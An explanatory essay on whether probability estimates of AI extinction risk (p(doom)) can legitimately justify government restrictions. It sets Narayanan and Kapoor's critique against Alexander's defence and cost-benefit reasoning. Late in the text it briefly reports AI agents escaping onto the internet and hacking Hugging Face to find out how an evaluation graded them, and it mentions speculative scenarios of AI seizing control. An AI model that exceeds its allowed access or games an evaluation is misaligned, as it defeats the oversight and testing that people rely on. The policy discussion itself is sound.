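# Whether probability estimates of AI extinction risk can justify government policy

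## The probabilities, the policies and the question of legitimacy

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction, and many of them put a probability on it, usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Extinction is one kind of existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Legislators have started to propose AI rules with these dangers in mind, and people on all sides of the debate now quote the numbers. Whether such a number can justify a rule is partly a question of forecasting, since the number may be badly wrong, and partly one of political philosophy, since the state would be restricting people who do not believe it.

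An official deciding whether to stop companies from publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download would want to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction, because a ban would hurt the firms, researchers and programmers who build on such models. Estimates of that probability vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate from the superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) treat this gap as one reason to keep such estimates out of policy, though they accept that a 10% chance over a few decades would make AI risk a top priority for society. At 0.1%, the case for a ban is far weaker. Averaging the two figures does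 not help much, because the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%.

### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the post as the one that made the term P(doom) mainstream. The estimate is precise for one of its kind, with an event (everyone dies), a period (ten years) and a lower bound (10%), but it includes no assumption about what governments and companies will do in the meantime.

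Journalists soon altered the figure. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported it as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in the quoted sentence. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the sentence correctly but a few lines later gave the figure as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, shortening the period from ten years to the end of 2030 raises the annual risk implied by a 10% chance from about 1% to nearly 2.5%.

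Most p(doom) figures are less precisely defined. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things people may mean: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The last is a conditional probability, which leaves open whether anyone will build one. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that there is a 10% chance of anyone building one, could honestly answer either 50% or 5%. The meaning of "doom" also varies. Scribner notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

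The missing assumption about policy is the hardest to supply. A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why with a comparison to asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, humanity would try to deflect it, so a forecast that assumes deflection gives a lower probability of impact than one that does not. An official who took the lower number as a reason not to prepare would make it wrong. Asteroid forecasters can avoid this problem by leaving human action out of the forecast. That doesn't work for AI, because AI exists only through human action, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, for ordinary commercial reasons. A forecaster can always describe two futures and give a probability for each, though, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

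The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) did something close to this in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios, one of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 under slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress. Readers can therefore tell what speed of progress each estimate assumes, but not what policy response, so part of the gap remains.

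Sudden extinction would also kill a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than the catastrophe in the panel's question. Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% within a decade is therefore far more pessimistic than the panel's 5% by 2050, even in the rapid world, because Hubinger gave a higher probability to a worse event over a shorter period. A p(doom) that includes loss of human control without mass death could consistently be higher than the panel's estimates.

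The table lists a few estimates, starting with those from 2026. The older ones are from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), whose list comes largely from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI.

| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | above 10% | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, August 2026 | "doom" | no date | 10–20% | Scribner |
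| Median expert on the panel, 2026, rapid progress | over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, slow progress | the same | by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI systems that make forecasts, 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | by 2050 | under 5% | Harford |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist, 2025 list | "doom" | no date | 99.9% | Grey and Segerie |
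| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 list | "doom" | no date | 10–25% | Grey and Segerie |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, 2025 list | "doom" | no date | under 0.01% | Grey and Segerie |

Scribner gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%. Compared with 99.9%, that cuts humanity's chance of survival from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but it is doubtful that anyone, including Yampolskiy, intends that distinction. When Hinton gave his 10–20% estimate in a CNN interview, he acknowledged that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

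### How the numbers entered politics

While chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan put her p(doom) at 15% and offered it as a sign of techno-optimism. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this bewildered experts. The two would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower, or about 0.015%. But 15% may well sound optimistic to someone whose colleagues talk of 50% or 90%.

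After three more years of AI progress, Hubinger's estimate, whose lower bound was below Khan's, helped to alarm Congress. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity, and had warned that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included some Republicans, among them Senator Ted Cruz, who cited legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

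Others drew the opposite lesson. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their credibility. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax on 14 September. The people in these exchanges were reacting to who had spoken and to how large 10% felt, and none of them had new data on the size of the risk.

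### Three ways to reach a probability

How much trust a probability deserves depends a good deal on how someone arrived at it, and Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three routes.

To estimate a driver's risk, a car insurer takes the accident records of drivers in the same city, narrows them by age or type of car, and calculates how often those drivers crashed. These past cases are the reference class. Choosing a different data set might shift the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

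When an event has never been recorded, a theory can sometimes extend the evidence from past frequencies to estimate its probability. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one through a series of steps, each of which a sceptic can check. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Extending that relation gives a rate for large impacts. A separate calculation, based on data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics, gives the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough for farming to collapse worldwide. If impacts above that threshold occur at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rT*), or about *r* times *T* when the product is small.

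Some events have no precedent, such as Greece leaving the euro, which many people expected in 2015 but which did not happen. No country had ever left, and no theory of currency unions yields a rate of departures. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, points out that one could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Each class has its own frequency, and the forecaster must judge which to use, how to weigh them, and how far to adjust for what is peculiar to Greece. The result is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly the forecaster believes something, whether or not a model or a data set produced it.

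The routes differ only by degree, since even the insurer uses judgement in choosing the records. But estimates of AI extinction risk depend on judgement far more than the estimate for Greece does. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but a superintelligence has little obvious resemblance to any of them. Nor is there a physical law for calculating a number of deaths from an AI system's abilities. The figures in the table, including the medians, are therefore judgements, though they may be good ones. A citizen who doubts a p(doom) can ask only for the forecaster's reasons or track record, because there are no accident records to check as there are for an insurer's figure.

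### What governments could do, and who would pay

Few of these concerns would arise if governments used the probability estimates only to decide how much to spend on research. Funding AI safety research takes money from taxpayers or from other research, but it does not force anyone in the AI industry to do anything differently.

A duty of disclosure would compel companies to report what their systems can do, how they tested them and what went wrong. Developers would have to spend staff time on this and give up some commercial secrecy. A restrictive policy is a measure backed by state force that limits what people or companies may do, and a duty of disclosure is the mildest kind.

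Mandatory testing goes further, because a company cannot sell its system until it passes, and customers wait longer. It hurts small developers more than large ones, since a test costs much the same whatever the size of the firm. OpenAI, one of the largest, said in September 2026 that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements, according to Reuters. A bipartisan bill that Solender describes, which would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into any AI system, goes about as far.

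The next policy is to limit open release, which means publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and modify it. People worried about catastrophe single out this practice because no one can recall the copies once they have spread. Limits would hurt small companies, academics and hobbyists who cannot afford to build their own models, while firms that sell access to closed models would face less competition. Narayanan and Kapoor use these limits as their example of a rule that needs an especially good explanation, because the burden is so uneven.

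Governments can restrict closed models too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Many of the people who lost access had no vote in the United States. The institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

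The strictest policy is a halt to development. On 23 September 2026 lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Developers, their employees and their investors would be the first to lose from a halt. People who might have gained from the systems that are never built would also lose, such as a patient whose disease one of those systems would have cured. These people cannot know who they are and are unlikely to lobby.

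The policies are ranked by how coercive they are, not by how much they cost. A generous research programme could easily cost more than a testing rule, but it takes only a little money from each taxpayer who thinks AI risk is nonsense. A developer who agrees with that taxpayer would lose their livelihood under a halt to AI development.

### Legitimacy

The government could tell that developer that the policy is right, but the developer disagrees and needs another reason to accept it. Legitimacy gives citizens such a reason even when they think a policy is wrong. People who voted against a government generally pay the taxes it introduces, even at a rate they think foolish. They would feel differently about the same rate if a minister had made it up overnight.

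A policy can be correct without being legitimate. Suppose a minister halts AI development on a private hunch, and evidence decades later shows the hunch was right. The halt was the right decision, but the people it ruined had no reason to accept it at the time. A policy can also be legitimate but mistaken. A legislature may hold open hearings, publish its evidence and impose tests that turn out to have been unnecessary.

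Legality is also distinct from legitimacy. A statute may give an agency broad power over exports or dangerous products, and the agency may act within that power while relying on a probability estimate it never explains. The affected companies would then face a lawful order but lack a reason to accept it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the missing element is explanation. "Justification is essential to legitimacy of government", they write, adding that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a demanding standard, and someone who thinks legitimacy comes mostly from elections and fair procedures would ask for less. It is also debatable whether a standard that suits religious and moral beliefs suits forecasts.

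A rule based on a p(doom) estimate raises two separate questions: whether the estimate is good enough to support the rule, and whether the government has explained it well enough to the people the rule will bind. A forecaster with a superb record might supply an accurate figure without giving reasons, leaving the developer with nothing to examine except who produced it. A government might also publish every step of a calculation whose assumptions are false.

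## The view that unexplained probabilities cannot justify restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made their case against using p(doom) in policy in July 2024. Most of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about forecasting, but the argument starts from what governments owe the people they restrict. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

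1. A government needs a justification before it limits people's freedom.
2. A controversial belief that reasonable people can reject does not provide one.
3. A policymaker who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.
4. The more a policy costs, and the more unevenly the cost falls, the better the explanation has to be.
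5. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, with a theory or with personal judgement.
6. For AI extinction, none of these yields a probability that a sceptic has good reason to accept.
7. So a government may not restrict people on the strength of such a probability.

Someone could accept all the political claims here and still think that AI forecasters are able to explain themselves well enough.

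### What a forecaster owes the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for their evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask when the subject is AI. Most probabilities come from some sound method, so people tend to trust numerical risk estimates more than verbal ones, even when the number is a guess.

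A tipster doesn't have to explain the odds on a horse race, because bettors are free to ignore them. A ban on publishing AI models is binding, so someone has to be able to explain to a programmer where the probability behind it came from. An official who has only the forecaster's number can't do this without the forecaster's help. Officials could avoid this dependence by building their own case for a ban, for instance from how AI systems behave in tests, but they would then have to explain that case, and it wouldn't rely on anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

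Narayanan and Kapoor call the rule against basing restrictions on beliefs that reasonable people can reject a core principle of liberal democracy. Philosophers associate it most closely with John Rawls. Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "reasonable", and how strict the rule is depends on the definition. If reasonable people accept any well-supported estimate, the rule only requires good evidence, but if they may still doubt an estimate after seeing good evidence, hardly any contested forecast could support a restriction.

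Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government could convince the people who would lose from limits on open models to make this sacrifice "because of a speculative future risk". Even an accurate probability would be only part of the answer, since a small firm would also want to know why it should bear the loss rather than the sellers of closed models.

### Why no route leads to a justified number

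Narayanan and Kapoor judge a reference class by how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the future one. The resemblance is nearly perfect for a coin toss and doubtful for Greece's exit from the euro, and they consider it far weaker still for AI extinction. They argue that we can learn nothing from the reference classes proposed for it, such as deadly accidents, about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it. This seems too strong, since past accidents give some idea of how well companies follow safety rules when they are in a hurry. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such cases offer qualitative insight, and it is hard to see how anyone would turn that insight into a percentage.

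They illustrate what a theory can do with a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, so the only unknown is which bust contains it. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain and assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions are right, the estimate has no bearing on whether people could control the AI.

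The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on it still needs past cases or a theory to draw on, and merely avoids having to show how they support the estimate. Their main evidence is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, with money on offer for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

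The forecasters did not base their written reasons on quantitative models. One reason was that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and another was that it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, killing everyone by accident. A more optimistic idea was that an AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

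They also reject a good track record as a substitute for an explanation. They argue that a forecaster who had called many elections correctly would still not convince anyone that aliens were about to land. They also calculate that, under the usual scoring methods, habitually overestimating the probability of very rare events barely changes a forecaster's score.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments is too broad, because it also applies to estimates of asteroid risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that an estimate of risk should allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. No model can supply that chance, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who follow Bostrom must be guessing. But astronomers' model of asteroid impacts could also be wrong, and no model can supply the chance of that either. The asteroid estimate is better than estimates of AI risk because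 thousands of recorded impacts leave less room for guesswork.

They also give little attention to a method between theory and bare judgement, in which a forecaster splits an event into steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the results. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes how the election forecaster Nate Silver used this method in 2015. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5 to the sixth power is about 1.6%). Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver probably erred by ignoring the correlation between the stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next.

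Silver's forecast was inaccurate, but because he showed his working, other people could find the weak step. A citizen facing a restriction could do the same with a published chain of reasoning about AI, even if every number in it was a judgement. Publishing the reasoning would provide some of the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want, and they are too quick to treat subjective estimates as a way of avoiding it.

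### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are inflated as well as unreliable. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they work among colleagues who think the same. Anyone who believes the technology is that powerful has good reason to fear it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasters have a similar problem. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement concerned with existential risk, and people who worry about such risks may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

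A community of election forecasters with a shared bias would discover it after a few elections. AI forecasters get no such correction, so Narayanan and Kapoor think these forecasters' estimates mostly reflect what they believed when they joined their community.

They also expect forecasters to anchor on published figures. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to settle the tournament's questions, its organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's estimates. Now that the medians are public, participants in a future tournament could do well by starting from them and adjusting a little, and their estimates might converge even if nobody had learned anything new. This would inflate later estimates only if the first medians were too high.

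A survey that titotal cites shows how strong anchoring can be. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it wanted the answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them the odds of some unlikely events beforehand, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000). The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be far off, but the survey can't show which, because asking for a percentage may push answers up and mentioning lightning may push them down. The respondents were members of the public, and people who have thought about the question for years may be less easily swayed.

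Modesty can also inflate an estimate. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is roughly 700 times too high.

Other errors push estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, as titotal notes, and some avoid information that might leave them feeling doomed. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that for someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail, the relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears. Four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail about 6% of the time, but this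 rises to 50% if whatever defeats one layer always defeats the others.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, but they leave them out mainly because they place the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions. Those advocates cite high estimates, so they must justify them and answer the worry that the estimates are inflated. If someone argued for restrictions from a low estimate, that estimate would deserve the same scrutiny.

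It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but doing so provides no evidence about the size of the risk. A prosecutor who fails to prove a charge has not shown that the defendant is innocent. Someone who agrees that the estimates have every bias Narayanan and Kapoor list still can't tell whether the real risk is above or below the experts' 3%.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

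They object to the evidence for these particular forecasts. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and they accept that forecasts about AI could in theory become good enough for policy, though they don't expect it. In September 2026, Scribner wrote that there was still no scientific way to determine the odds.

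They do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity or as a help to companies and other private decision makers. This exemption makes sense for an investor who risks only their own money. It is harder to defend for an AI company. If its leaders believe that their product has a 10% chance of killing everyone, then by their own estimate their decision to build it puts everyone at risk, even though no government made that decision.

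Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, because these come true or fail soon enough for people to learn which forecasters to trust. But even these forecasts can mislead. In 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would prefer forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending. They also think a lower-stakes policy, such as preparing for economic disruption, has less need for a forecast that every reasonable person would accept.

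They ask forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind their numbers, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. Policymakers could then judge whether the justification meets "the threshold that they are comfortable with". This is in tension with the start of their argument, where the justification had to satisfy the citizens being restricted rather than the official. They also reject the tournament's numbers despite its openness, and do not say how much explanation would be enough.

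### Does uncertainty cut both ways?

Near the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They add that such restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" and promise to argue the point later. This is itself a claim about the probability of a catastrophe, with no reference class or established theory behind it, and in 2024 they did not explain it.

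In a comment under the essay, a reader named Aryeh Englander was willing to grant that the forecasts are unreliable. But Englander argued that nobody can then be confident that restrictions would raise the risk, so it is unclear whether governments should restrict AI development or leave it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether the policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

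The rule against limiting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject does not exclude Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because a government that leaves developers alone is not limiting their freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't need the claim. On their view, if a government has to justify a restriction and can't, the restriction is illegitimate whether it would have raised or lowered the risk.

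The claim matters most to people who already think the risk is high, because it would give them a safety reason to oppose restrictions. They could fairly ask for the same kind of explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasters. It may be a little easier to provide, since it is possible to know that something raises a risk without knowing how high the risk is, as a doctor can with smoking and cancer. But doctors can rely on the records of many smokers, and there are no comparable records of civilisations that restricted AI.

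Englander's objection is strongest against the inference from "nobody knows the risk" to "governments should not restrict AI". Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor must assume that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions, and someone who thinks that exposing people to a possible catastrophe also requires a justification would place that burden differently.

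Alexander had made a related objection in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. He imagines an encounter with an alien starship a hundred miles long. It could end in perhaps a hundred ways, but it would be silly to conclude that humanity therefore had only a 1% chance of dying. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make that mistake, since they never infer a low risk from the number of possible outcomes. But their own alien example involved a probability with no evidence behind it. People who could see a starship would have evidence, even if they had no way to turn it into a probability, and few of them would want their government to wait for a reference class before acting.

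People disagree about whether AI resembles the starship, but the case for the comparison is stronger than it was in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that by September 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

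### How the position has developed

Since 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified their claim that restrictions raise the risk and explained it better. Their next major essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet. According to a critique by oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue in the essay that drastic interventions will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. This is easier to accept than the unqualified claim of 2024, but less useful to an official who doesn't know whether AI will turn out to be normal technology.

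The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, describes how restrictions could backfire. It argues that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands is a brittle strategy because it relies on a single chokepoint. Rivals can match the leading models within months, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions. The damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences.

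A sceptic can examine each step of this argument, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor offered in 2024. But it is mainly about malicious people misusing AI, and it applies less obviously to a halt intended to prevent superintelligence. Informed people also dispute the outlook behind it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One is that people can keep AI safe by controlling what it can do, without also making sure it has the right goals.

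In the May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain in more detail when a restriction needs an especially strong justification. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They say precaution is sometimes warranted, so a lack of past disasters does not rule out a restriction.

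This test is more lenient toward some strict policies than one might expect. A limit on open models burdens developers for what malicious users might do. But a company is responsible if it loses control of its own AI, so a rule against building such a system burdens the right party. If Congress passed a permanent ban on superintelligence in the ordinary way, the ban would arguably have only one of the three features, a response to anticipated harm, even though it is among the most costly policies proposed. Cost was central to the demand for explanation in 2024, and it should be part of the newer test too.

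Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the 2024 essay. *At a glance*, a guide to their work that they updated in 2026, still lists it as foundational. But in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their AI agents do, and they want standards for how companies organise their safety work. To justify these burdens, they point to past incidents, which a developer who doubts them can check.

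## The view that considered probabilities belong in cost-benefit decisions

An official who rejects a restriction on AI because extinction seems "very unlikely" has made an estimate, as has one who accepts it because the risk seems to be 10%. Deciding what to do about a catastrophe that has never happened requires some view of how likely it is. People who defend judged probabilities prefer that officials state this view as a number, so that others can compare it with their own and work out what follows from it.

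### What a number adds

Scott Alexander defended the practice in March 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, four months before Narayanan and Kapoor attacked its use in policy. Alexander imagines that space agencies hire experts to assess whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The experts discover fatal flaws in the rockets and, without building a mathematical model, conclude that a landing is very unlikely. But "very unlikely" also describes the lower chances of reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. An agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" covers both, so the experts would be clearer if they gave a number.

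Alexander argues that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. This is a reply to the worry that 5% sounds as if the experts had measured something. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone who has to bet on a coin they suspect is biased, without knowing which way, would also use 50%. People who want to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask, just as they would have to ask someone who answered "I'm not sure".

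This seems right about what the number means, but a decision maker often needs to know about the evidence too. Someone who has to bet on the next toss should treat the two coins alike, but if they can watch twenty tosses first, they should watch the suspicious coin rather than the fair one, because they might discover a bias. Similarly, the thinner the evidence behind an official's 3% estimate of extinction risk, the more there may be to gain from research or from a rule that is easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can have very different implications for policy, think AI forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion, two of the things that should give a policymaker confidence.

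Critics also complain that people quote probabilities instead of giving reasons. Alexander compares saying that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, sees a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from AI with saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither statement is an argument, but the listener learns from each that someone who knows the subject has reasons, and can look them up. Bengio's are in papers, blog posts and interviews. The comparison is weaker than Alexander suggests, because climatologists agree with each other, whereas Yann LeCun, who is as eminent as Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01% and has also explained his reasons in public. An official who reads both has to judge their arguments without help from the two percentages.

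Some forecasters have records good enough to make their estimates useful even without the reasons behind them. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. Events to which the team assigns a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. If it gave President Biden a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who acted on that figure would do better in the long run than one who picked a number at random. Alexander sees no point in refusing to call such a number a probability, and thinks people should express even their shakier opinions about AI as probabilities.

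An oil trader can check the team's record on politics, but nobody has a record on extinction. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay by a sympathetic critic, uses poker to illustrate the difference. Calculating the odds of an opponent's hand helps a player who knows the rules and the deck, but someone who has never heard of cards should first find out what the game is. The critic would rely on long-range forecasts if forecasters did well on near-term questions, if we understood why, and if there were reason to think that similar forces drive distant events, but doubts that forecasts of advanced AI meet this standard. Alexander's oil trader example is therefore a much better argument for using judged probabilities in general than for using any particular p(doom).

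Numbers also make it easier to track a growing danger and to hold people to account afterwards. In the winter of 2021–22, some commentators wrote that Russia would probably not invade Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Nobody will ever grade a forecast of extinction, but a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong about the pace of AI progress deserves less trust about extinction risk too. The same applies to optimists, but a sceptic who only calls the risk negligible has made no claim that later evidence could count against.

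How people change their estimates can also show why they disagree. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack shuts down a power grid, and a sceptic raises their estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand while a pessimist stays at about 10%. Probably the pessimist had expected such an attack and the sceptic had not. The two could then argue about what else they expect in the next few years, a disagreement they have some hope of settling.

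Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this, because their objection is that a government needs more justification to restrict people than a person needs to make a private decision. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that a government cannot easily avoid relying on a probability, because rejecting a cheap measure that would remove much of the risk means acting as if the risk were tiny. They would rather work out how small the risk must be to justify rejecting the measure.

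### From a probability to a decision

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $100. An official who follows this method subtracts each option's expected costs from its expected benefits and picks the option with the highest result.

The official needs the value of a statistical life to weigh deaths against dollars. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to find it. Researchers can ask people how much they would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, or observe how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical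 life is then $10 million, which doesn't mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for that sum. The US Department of Transportation set its value at $14.2 million in March 2026, but $10 million makes the arithmetic easier.

Suppose a rule on AI would cost each of 330 million Americans $500, or $165 billion in total, and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. The table shows what the rule is worth to each person at four probabilities of extinction. The first two are the median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

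| Probability of extinction | Value per person of removing all the risk | Value per person of removing a tenth | Worth $500? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $300,000 | $30,000 | yes |
| 0.38% | $38,000 | $3,800 | yes |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 | no |
| one in a million | $10 | $1 | no |

The rule's benefit to each person is *p* × *f* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of extinction, *f* is the share of the risk that the rule removes and *L* is the loss if extinction happens, here $10 million. The rule covers its cost *C* when this product is at least *C*, so the break-even probability is

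*p* = *C* / (*f* × *L*) = $500 / (0.1 × $10 million) = 0.05%.

An official considering this rule doesn't have to decide whether the AI experts or the superforecasters are right, because both medians are well above 0.05%. The official would have to decide between the superforecasters and someone who says 0.01%, because the rule fails at that probability. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters could matter for a costlier rule, such as a halt to AI development. If the halt also removed a tenth of the risk and cost between $3,800 and $30,000 per person, it would pass at the experts' 3% and fail at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

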